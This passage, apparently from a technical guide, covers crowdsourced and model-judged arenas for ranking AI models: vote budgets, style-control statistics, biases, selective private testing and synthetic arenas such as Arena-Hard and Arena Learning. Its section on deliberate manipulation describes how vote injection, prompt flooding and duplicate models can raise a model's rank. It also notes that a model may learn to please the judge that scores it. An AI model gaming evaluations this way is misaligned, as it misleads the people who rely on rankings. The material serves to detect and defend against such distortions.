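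3D Arena shows each object's polygon count and lets voters inspect its wireframe, so they can check the structure that professionals care about. Ebert notes that people in the community often say they value clean structure, but they tend to vote for visual appeal. To find out whether an animator could use an object, an organiser has to recruit animators or ask about usability separately, much as the Basque arena asked about content and language.

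### Paying voters and charging laboratories

Yupp tried to build an arena as a market between users and AI laboratories. It opened in June 2025 with more than 500 models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Users spent credits on prompts and earned them by rating the answers, with more credits for better feedback. Later that year, some users could exchange their credits for money. Yupp sold the resulting data to laboratories, according to *Paid to use AI*, Nico's newsletter article about the company's failure.

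Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, had founded it with Gilad Mishne, a former Google colleague, and raised $33 million. Gupta wrote in the announcement, which Infinity Compliance quotes, that it was better to admit early what wasn't working and return the remaining money to investors. More than 1.3 million people had signed up and several laboratories were paying, but the product had not caught on enough. Gupta blamed a change in the market: "The future is not just models but agentic systems." In this account, systems that use tools and carry out whole tasks had made it hard to earn enough from crowdsourced comparisons of models.

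Before it closed, Yupp attracted 1.3 million users in less than ten months, and Nico reports millions of preferences a month. This suggests that free access and credits can draw a large general audience. These figures don't show how many users kept voting or how carefully they read. Nico argues that comparing answers is interesting at first but most people eventually want one system that works. If so, an arena has to keep finding new voters even after a successful launch.

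Paying for better feedback also seems safer than rewarding activity, as the Basque prizes did, but the operator then has to decide which feedback is good. If the operator rewards agreement with other voters, people can earn more by guessing the popular answer than by giving their own opinion.

Some laboratories paid Yupp, but not enough to sustain the company. Nico adds that laboratories were moving their spending from broad consumer feedback to data from specialists. Gupta's explanation can't be complete, because Arena sells similar evaluations and its revenue was growing quickly at the same time. The largest laboratories already quoted Arena's rankings in their announcements. Customers seem to prefer the most widely read leaderboard, which makes it hard for a second general arena to earn money even with plenty of voters.

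A university or a ministry can run an arena without selling the votes it collects, but someone still has to pay for the models' answers. compar:IA at first relied on free computing credits from partners that included Google and Microsoft. It now pays for each answer itself, which makes its costs more predictable and frees it from depending on companies whose models it ranks.

### Choosing a design that fits the voters

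The arenas collected votes at very different speeds. The average number of battles for the Basque arena is based on the assumption that all 21 models in the study took part.

| Arena | How it found voters | Duration | Votes | Votes a day | Average battles per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque arena | Public campaign with prizes | 14 days | 12,890 | 920 | 1,200 |
| compar:IA | Free public service, schools | 16 months | More than 250,000, probably including reactions | 520 | 2,400 (French votes with a winner) |
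| SciArena | Trained researchers, then the public | About 8 months | 20,832 | 85 | 1,100 |
| 3D Arena | Hugging Face users, quick votes | About a year | 123,243, possibly two per comparison | Up to 350 | 5,900 |

The Basque campaign collected votes faster than the French site, despite having far fewer potential voters. A deadline gives people a reason to vote this week, and an organiser can more easily ask newspapers, schools and associations for two weeks of attention than for two years. The pace would probably have dropped if the campaign had continued.

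An institution that wants a model for its own staff may need far fewer votes. If a hospital wanted to compare five models for writing discharge letters with the help of 60 clinicians, about 720 decisive votes would give each model nearly 290 battles and an interval of about ±40 points. Each clinician would cast 12 votes, which would take 48 minutes at four minutes a vote. A measured gap of more than about 50 points, equivalent to a 57% win rate, would then probably not be due to chance. Intervals of ±20 points would take four times as many votes and more than three hours per clinician.

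The hospital should therefore publish tiers, such as two models that are clearly good, two that are acceptable and one to avoid. If it published exact ranks, staff might argue about differences that the votes can't confirm. The ranking might not hold for another hospital, because the same few clinicians would cast all the votes, but this hospital is choosing a model for those clinicians to use.

An organiser who has no such staff and can't rely on volunteers can pay experts. At an assumed $150 an hour, 720 votes at four minutes each would cost about $7,200, while 5,000 votes for ten models would cost $50,000. Paying by the hour gives experts less reason to hurry than paying by the vote. The organiser can also mix in a few battles where one answer is off-topic, as RSI Arena did, to check that the experts are reading the answers.

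Leaving out models saves more votes than almost any other choice. An organiser can start with a few models and drop any that fall clearly behind, so that later votes go to models people might still choose. SciArena would have had more votes on GPT-5.1 if it had stopped testing some of its weakest models earlier.

Preset prompts make voting quicker and cheaper, but they remove what attracts many volunteers, which is free help with their own questions. Visitors to compar:IA use its suggested prompts for fewer than 6% of queries. A fixed set is therefore better for paid experts, or for tasks like 3D Arena's, where people enjoy looking at the results. The hospital's clinicians could judge letters for the same 50 invented patients, which would also keep real patient records out of the test. Several could judge the same pair, so the hospital would see where they disagree.

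The ranking from a short campaign soon goes out of date because adding a new model requires new votes. The Basque ranking, for example, compares models from 2024. A second campaign could include two or three models from the first, so that battles against them link the old scores to the new ones. Between campaigns, Basque benchmarks can partly substitute for votes. Sainz and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.8 between average results on Basque benchmarks and the arena's ranking, while Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. Much of this agreement probably comes from the large differences between good and poor versions of Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque benchmark, but Basque speakers preferred GPT-4o, so choosing between closely matched leading models would still require new votes.

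## Finding and correcting distortions in a ranking

More votes narrow the confidence intervals around the scores, but they don't remove an error that pushes many votes in the same direction. If voters favour long answers, the scores will still reflect that preference after a million votes. An operator has to find such errors, estimate their size and decide whether to correct the scores for them.

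### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many users' experience suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributes part of this to how the models wrote. The team added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for the length of the answers and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages:

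P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference sways votes. For length,

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) gives a z of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The team then rescaled each z to have a standard deviation of 1 across all battles.

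This adjustment, called style control, fits the γ values and the strengths together. It can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because every model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long, the fit attributes the extra wins to the length term instead of to the models' strengths. The fitted strengths then estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

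LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so an answer one standard deviation longer has e^0.249, or 1.28, times the odds of winning. Between equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of the time, the same advantage as a 43-point lead. The coefficient for lists was only 0.031, equivalent to about 5 points, and those for headers and bold text were even smaller. When the team left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

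With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. It made an exception for search that August, when it noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently.

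LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, extended the method to emoji and tone. A Gemini model sorted answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. However, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, so most of that advantage probably came from other differences between the answers. Emoji had almost no effect.

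An operator shouldn't reuse another arena's coefficients. The table compares LMSYS's values with those Huang and colleagues estimated in the two rounds of RSI Arena, from 795 and 1,096 votes. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | RSI Arena, second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
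| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The first-round interval for length includes zero, but the longer answer won 72% of that round's decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this advantage came from formatting and from better models writing longer answers. A few hundred votes are enough to show that style matters, but not to identify which part of it matters most.

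### Is good formatting a bias or a merit?

Style control removes the effect of length whether or not the extra length is useful. LMSYS concedes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer longer and better. In that case, the adjustment removes some of the quality the arena is supposed to measure.

In RSI Arena, for example, a model trained by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, with a median answer of only 61 tokens. The agent then received the votes on its model and had three days to improve it. Its median answer in the second round was 508 tokens. The model's raw score rose from 386 points below NVIDIA Instruct, the reference model in both rounds, to 81 below. With style control, the gap shrank from 207 points to 35. The model improved by more than the length terms could explain, perhaps because many of its earlier answers had been incomplete. Another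 agent's model gained 98 points on NVIDIA Instruct with answers of about the same length as before, so longer answers weren't the only way to improve.

An adjusted score also doesn't predict what people will choose. In the second round, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 1,061 with style control, and NVIDIA Instruct scored 1,054. But in a short extra round of voting, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of their 65 battles and lost 18. Voters saw the answers with their actual length and formatting, so the unadjusted scores, which put NVIDIA Instruct 93 points ahead, predicted the result better.

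The largest recent study of style, *What Wins a Vote?*, uses votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. When the fit included only formatting, each standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 19%. Adding length and several measures of language reduced this effect to 11%. One of those measures, variety of vocabulary, had a larger effect of nearly 17%. When the fit included all these terms, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking.

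On 27 July 2026, turning on style control on compar:IA's own leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead isn't evidence that the change was a correction, so the researchers compared the rankings with benchmarks that use no arena votes. The rank correlation with a broad index of benchmark results was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.703 after controlling for formatting. On all seven benchmarks they tested, the raw ranking agreed slightly better than the formatting-controlled one, though chance could explain each difference.

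Style control therefore didn't bring the ranking closer to measured capability. But this doesn't prove that formatting makes an answer better, because exams with short correct answers hardly test whether a reader can follow an explanation. The index also lacked scores for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved furthest.

A single coefficient can also average out opposite effects. In the same study, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% on coding prompts and lowered them by 6% on writing prompts, although the method for sorting prompts was rough. Across all prompts, the effect was close to zero. Bold text had an effect of 30% after a single prompt but only 7% in longer conversations. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make them care less about formatting.

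To measure the effect of presentation directly, the operator could show voters the same answer twice, once as plain text and once with headers and bold passages, so that only the formatting could explain their preference. Someone would still have to decide whether easier reading should count. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers probably wants it to count, while a developer whose software processes the answers may not. Publishing both rankings, as the French researchers recommend, lets each use the one that fits its needs.

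An arena can also reduce the effect of style before anyone votes. *SocialArena* (2026), which tests models in role-play, asks people to judge short answers by detailed criteria and justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons, but the median difference in length was three tokens, so a bias toward longer answers would have had little effect. Asking for reasons might help with longer answers too, but it makes every vote slower.

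### Left-hand answers and familiar companies

The approach used in style control can also correct for other preferences. For example, Arena inserts battles into direct chats, and when it analysed these votes in May 2026, it found that users favoured the left-hand answer and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

A preference for the left doesn't help any particular model if each appears equally often on both sides. It mainly adds noise and pulls win rates slightly towards 50%. The company effect doesn't cancel out, because popular companies have more users in direct chats. A Claude model has an advantage in a battle if another Claude model wrote the conversation so far, and a model from a small company rarely gets this advantage.

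Arena added a term for each effect to its fit for the text, vision, search and document rankings. With A as the left-hand model, the correction amounts to adding

p × d + q × s

to a − b and the style terms. Here d is 1 for battles from direct chats and 0 for others. The value of s is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates p and q from the votes. If q were 0.2, for example, sharing a company with the earlier turns would be worth 35 points, and the correction would remove that advantage.

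The correction may remove too much. Somebody who chose to talk to Claude may prefer the way Claude models answer, and the company term can't distinguish that preference from familiarity. The term also assumes the same effect for every company and user. To separate preference from familiarity, Arena could compare votes from people who chose the earlier model with votes from people who got it at random.

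The effect of an answer's position differs between sites, so it is safer to measure it than to assume it. On compar:IA, the first of the two models won 49.94% of decisive votes, which shows almost no position bias. In *SocialArena*, judges chose the second answer in 43.6% of comparisons and the first in 39.2%.

### One score for several audiences

A single score averages over groups that may disagree. Suppose model A wins 60% of its English battles against model B but only 40% of those in other languages. If 77% of votes are on English prompts, as in Chatbot Arena's early data, A wins about 55% overall and leads by 38 rating points. If the English share falls to 52%, close to its level in mid-2025, A's lead shrinks to 3 points, even though neither the models nor the voters' tastes have changed.

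*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, from May 2026, argues that such disagreement makes the overall ranking nearly useless. It uses 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. Part of its evidence is that most votes cancel out, meaning that a vote for model A over model B is matched by another for B over A. The paper gives the share of votes that cancel out as nearly two thirds in one place and 72% in another.

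But votes cancel even without separate audiences that have different preferences. If every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring A to B, A would win 64 of 100 battles on average. The 36 votes for B would then cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72% of all votes would cancel.

The paper also understates the differences at the top. It notes that Arena's top 50 models were within 50 points of each other in May and calculates that the first would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time, but it gets this figure by using e instead of 10 in the chess formula. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means a 57% win rate. A lead of that size may matter little to one user, but with thousands of votes per model, it is well outside the margin of error.

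The evidence on language is more interesting but needs a better test. When the researchers fitted a separate ranking for each language, the gaps between the best and worst models became up to a hundred times as wide. They interpret this as strong agreement within each language. But some groups had as few as 50 votes, and a Bradley-Terry fit produces very large gaps when a model has fought only a few battles and won or lost them all. Random groups of votes had smaller gaps, so language may well matter, but this comparison is only fair if the random groups were equally small. The researchers also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it.

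The paper proposes a small collection of rankings as a remedy. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five fits it, even if nobody specified in advance which one applies. A ranking with wide gaps between models and its exact reverse would together cover almost every vote without predicting anything. A convincing test would assign each new vote to a ranking using only the vote's language and topic, then check whether that ranking predicted the winner.

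Rankings for individual users have a similar problem. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), the rankings of 115 active Chatbot Arena users had an average rank correlation of only 0.043 with the overall Bradley-Terry ranking, with individual correlations from −0.547 to 0.747. The low correlations could reflect very different tastes, but they could also reflect noise, because a ranking based on one person's votes is extremely uncertain. One way to separate the two explanations would be to simulate users who all share the overall preferences, give each as many votes as a real user, and see how low the correlations fall.

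*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) argues that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats real disagreement as noise around one agreed ranking, and that one user's votes may reveal little about another's preferences.

Some disagreement among users doesn't show up in the vote totals. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, ten equally large groups all rank f fourth but disagree about the other models. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins every pairing by 60% to 40%, so Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking for both.

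The top three models, a, b and c, suit the second population well, because they include every user's favourite. In the first population, they are the three models that 40% of users like least. Subject categories wouldn't help if the two camps asked the same kinds of questions. The operator would need to know which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a different rule for the top of a leaderboard. If it lists k models, no more than about 1/k of users should prefer any one excluded model to all of those listed. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so f should move up. The rule gives a large minority a model it likes, even if that model loses most of its battles.

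The rule is harder to apply than Bradley-Terry because the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly in proportion to k, and most visitors cast only a few votes. The mathematical guarantee is also loose, allowing about 16 times the ideal share of dissatisfied users. For lists of 16 models or fewer, the allowed share is at least 100%, so the guarantee excludes nothing. In experiments based on Arena data, the method did better than its guarantee, while the ordinary ranking sometimes violated the rule.

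For most arenas, the practical correction is to publish separate rankings for languages and tasks with enough votes, and to state the mix of languages and tasks behind the overall score. An organisation can then weight the groups to match its own users. Each separate ranking has fewer votes and therefore wider confidence intervals, so a surprising order in a rare language may be due to chance. Methods that predict a ranking for each prompt are meant to reduce this uncertainty by sharing information between similar prompts.

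### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also raise a score without changing how anyone votes. Suppose it privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and collects about 1,200 votes on each, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be 1.54 standard errors too high by chance, so the top-scoring version will look about 15 points better than it is.

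| Equal versions tested | Average overestimate of the best, with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) brought this problem to wide attention. The researchers examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Developers could choose which result to make public. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

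To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but choosing the best score takes advantage of this noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, picking the higher score from two identical models adds 6 points on average.

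The two sides disagreed much more about the likely size of the effect. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty versions in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The rule for estimating intervals from vote counts gives a gain of about 14 points for 50 equally strong versions, so LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only cause.

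Versions of a model usually differ in quality, which explains part of the disagreement. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The version with the highest measured score will be about 34 points above the average version. About 28 of those points reflect real quality and will remain when new people vote, while about 7 are luck. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require measured scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a lot for versions of one model. Singh and colleagues also tested two real variants of another Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. This 38-point gap was larger than the one between the identical copies, but chance could still explain it.

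LMArena sees no harm in the real part of the gain. According to The Decoder, the company called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This defence is fair if the ranking is only meant to show what Arena's voters like. But many readers take the ranking as a general measure of quality, and it can mislead them when a version was chosen because it appeals to these voters.

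### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues tested one version of a model, they received 5.9% of the prompts on the site, and with three versions they received 19.4%. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka.

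LMArena defended showing the best models more often, and said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also disputed the claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, putting their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own total to nearly 39%.

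Arena data can be useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of examples and tested it on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 Arena-style prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena.

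### Llama 4 and the current rules

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the public model didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. When LMArena controlled for style and tone that month, this experimental version dropped in the ranking. Even a perfect adjustment would only have corrected the score of a model that the public couldn't use.

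Arena's current rules require developers who offer a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list contained only 47.

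Developers may still test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the ones that do badly. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, but the current rules include neither measure. The main safeguard is the "preliminary" mark on the scores of privately tested models. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised this mark only for developers who tested more than ten versions at once, and said it would remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove the mark.

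If the old votes still count, new votes remove the lucky part of a score gradually. In the example with ten equal versions, the winner started with 1,200 votes and an overestimate of 15 points. After 2,000 new votes, the overestimate would be about 6 points. Using only votes cast after the release would remove the error immediately but widen the interval. An operator can also compare scores from before and after release across many models. If scores usually fall after release, selective testing is a likely cause.

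If a developer has tuned a model to voters' tastes, new votes can't remove its advantage, because the new voters will probably share those tastes. Comparing the ranking with other tests can reveal such tuning. If a model does far better on Arena than on tests of accuracy or specialist work, a buyer should find out why before relying on its rank.

### Deliberate manipulation

The distortions described so far can arise even if everyone follows the rules. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied how dishonest participants could manipulate a ranking by influencing votes, prompts or the list of competing models. In simulations on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, each kind of manipulation could raise a model by up to 15–20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Nearly every model tested could benefit.

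The largest effects required a lot of interference. The simulations added up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the data, or up to ten copies of a competing model. But many models rose two or three places with less than 2% of the votes. Counting places can also exaggerate the damage, because a small change in score can move a model past several rivals with similar scores.

These rankings are vulnerable partly because Bradley-Terry is closely related to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. When all pairs of models meet equally often, Bradley-Terry also ranks them by total wins. A model's place therefore depends on its results against every other model, including those that no reader cares about.

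Suppose 60 of 100 voters in an election prefer A to B, so A wins. Then C enters. The same 60 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B now wins, although 60% of voters still prefer A to B. The order of two leading models on an arena can depend in the same way on which weaker models are in the pool. It can also depend on the mix of prompts, because every vote adds to the same totals.

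Fleisig and colleagues propose a defence against each kind of manipulation. Arenas already screen for abnormal voters, which makes large numbers of dishonest votes harder to add, and limit repeated prompts, which reduces the influence of any one question. Giving each language a fixed weight would stop a sudden flood of prompts in one language from changing the overall score. Limiting near-identical models from the same developer would reduce the effect of extra entrants, whether or not anyone added them on purpose.

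These measures also have drawbacks. A screen that compares people with the majority can exclude an honest voter with unusual tastes. Fixed weights give a few votes in a rare language a lot of influence, which makes the scores less certain and could give a manipulator a new target. Preset prompts offer stronger protection but put off volunteers.

An operator can test how fragile its ranking is by removing one family of models at a time and recalculating the ranks of the others, as Fleisig and colleagues did. If the leader changes when a family of minor models is removed, the operator should report a tie at the top, even if the confidence intervals don't overlap.

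## Building an arena with language models as voters

An operator who can't find enough voters can have a language model choose between the answers. The result is a synthetic arena, a head-to-head ranking in which models or existing data supply the prompts, the votes or both. It needs no crowd, but the operator has to provide the prompts and votes that visitors supply in a human arena.

### The procedure

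1. Collect prompts. Arena's users write their own, so the prompts reflect what those users want. The operator of a synthetic arena has to take prompts from old conversations, write them or have a model write them, and choose the mix of topics, languages and difficulty.

2. Generate answers. Every model answers every prompt once, and the operator stores the results. With 20 models and 500 prompts, that makes 10,000 answers, each of which can appear in many comparisons. No user is there to send a follow-up, so testing longer conversations requires recorded or simulated ones.

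3. Choose pairings. A human arena has to ration its visitors' votes. A synthetic arena can compare every pair of models if the operator pays for it, compare each model with a single baseline, or concentrate on models of similar strength.

4. Judge each pair of answers in both orders. A user knows what she wanted from her prompt, but a model judge sees only the text, so the operator has to define what "better" means. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ask which response better serves the user's request, and request a short justification and a verdict of A, B or tie. They then swap the answers and ask again. If the judge picks a different model the second time, they record a tie.

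5. Fit the scores and calculate intervals. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same as for human votes, but the judgments are less independent. A human arena has many voters with different prompts, whereas here thousands of judgments may share 500 prompts and one judge. The bootstrap should therefore redraw whole prompts, each with all its judgments. In simulations by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, 95% intervals that treated judgments as independent contained the true win probability only 83–84% of the time. Grouping the judgments by prompt raised this to 94–95%.

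As with human votes, the intervals don't include any bias that affects every comparison, such as a judge's liking for one style.

### What 20 models and 500 prompts cost

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair on 500 prompts in both orders takes 190 × 500 × 2 = 190,000 judgments. Using one of the 20 models as a baseline and comparing the other 19 only with it takes 19 × 500 × 2 = 19,000. Adding another model later takes 20,000 judgments if it is compared with every existing model, and 1,000 if it is compared only with the baseline.

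Judging has become much cheaper. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) paid about $20 for 1,000 judgments. Han and Kim paid about $157 for 60,000 judgments, or about $2.60 per 1,000, using five current models, some of them small. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports prices from $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 for judges the team ran with its own instructions. The table applies three of these prices to the example and leaves out the cost of generating the answers.

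| Judge | Price per 1,000 judgments | One baseline | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 (Li and colleagues) | $20 | $380 | $3,800 |
| Average of five judges, 2026 (Han and Kim) | $2.60 | $50 | $500 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2026 (Lushtaku and colleagues) | $0.25 | $5 | $48 |

$500 would buy only about 50 expert votes at $10 each. With language models as voters, an operator can often afford to compare every pair of models, but comparing each model only with a baseline still makes sense for frequent tests, such as checking every version of a model during training.

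The baseline has to be close in strength to the models being ranked. With 500 prompts, a model that wins half its comparisons gets a 95% interval of about ±30 points, but one that wins only 5% gets about ±70. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested small models against a strong baseline, EuroLLM-9B, Apertus-8B and Tiny Aya each won only 1–2% of comparisons, too few to rank them. Against an older baseline, Tiny Aya was clearly ahead, winning 15% of comparisons while the other two each won 9%.

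Comparing every model with a single good baseline gives nearly the same ranking as judging all pairs of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Single-baseline rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the all-pairs ranking, so they ordered about 95% of pairs the same way. Their average tau with Arena's human ranking was only 0.48, which means they agreed on about 74% of pairs. Judging all pairs would probably not have closed most of that gap, since it gives nearly the same ranking as a single baseline.

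### Arena-Hard: difficult prompts and one baseline

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each quality it had out of the seven that define Arena's "hard prompts" category. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. Scoring all the prompts cost about $500.

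To test a model, the benchmark compares its 500 answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, first writes its own answer to check the other two against. It then rates the pair on a five-point scale, and a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge rates each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model.

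The resulting ranking of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's English ranking from April 2024. The paper's better-known figure of 98.6% comes from a comparison with votes on hard English prompts only, with style control applied to both rankings.

The researchers applied the same method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The ranking from 250 selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.46 for 250 random prompts from the same collection. Difficult prompts separate models more clearly, so a few hundred are enough. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities favour technical work. A ranking for travel advice or comforting messages would need other criteria.

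The correlation also depended on the judge. On the same prompts, it was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama-3-70B. Combining GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini raised it to 0.97. These judges are now several generations old. Arena-Hard's second version has 750 prompts, with separate baselines for hard prompts and creative writing. It uses newer judges, GPT-4.1 by default and Gemini 2.5 for the official leaderboard.

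### Arena Learning: battles that also train a model

In *Arena Learning* (2024), Luo, Sun and colleagues simulated a whole arena at Microsoft. They sorted a large collection of prompts into 500 groups and took two from each for variety. They then took 20 from each group, had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of these 10,000, and kept the 1,000 it rated hardest. The combined set of 2,000 includes many conversations with several turns, unlike Arena-Hard.

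The researchers compared 32 models in all pairs, for a total of about a million battles. In each battle, Llama-3-70B scored both answers from 1 to 10, with the answers presented in both orders, and the higher score won. On 16 graphics processors, generating the answers took three days and judging them took six. They estimate that Chatbot Arena needed about a year to collect as many votes.

The simulated ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with Chatbot Arena's English ranking of June 2024, but the gaps between models differed. GPT-4o led Mistral-7B by 257 points on Chatbot Arena, which implies that it wins 81% of their battles, and by 501 points in the simulation, which implies 95%. Getting most of the order right was easier because the models ranged from very weak to very strong.

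Luo and colleagues used further battles to train their own model, WizardLM-β. They had it compete with three stronger models on new prompts and looked for battles it lost by a clear margin. They first trained it to imitate the winning answers, then trained it on pairs of winning and losing answers to make it more likely to write answers like the winners. They then put the improved model through another round of battles.

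After three rounds, the version with 7 billion parameters had risen from 871 points to 1,274, with 343 of the 403 points gained in the first round. A model trained on 10,000 examples chosen by lost battles scored 1,108, compared with 1,079 for one trained on all 30,000 available examples.

Llama-3-70B both chose the training examples and scored the result, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to give answers that it rates highly. This can't explain the whole gain, because the model also improved from 54% to 66% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Still, an operator who trains a model this way should evaluate it with a different judge.

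### Auto-Arena: an examiner, a debate and a committee

Arena-Hard and Arena Learning rely on prompts that people have already written. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model write them instead. For each pair of competitors, this examiner model writes five questions in each of eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics.

The two models then debate each question in three rounds. In the first, model A answers, model B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A responds. They swap roles in the second round. In the third, each criticises the other and asks another question. The debate is meant to expose weaknesses that a single answer would not show. It also makes memorising the original question less useful.

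A committee of the five highest-ranked models from outside the competitors' families decides the winner of each debate. Each judge writes a verdict, reads the other verdicts and may change its own before a majority vote. To save money, the tournament pairs models of similar rank. With 20 models, each meets five opponents, which makes 50 pairs and 2,000 debates. The committee makes 20,000 judgments, about as many as in the baseline example, but each judge has to read a long debate, and the competitors have to write 16,000 turns.

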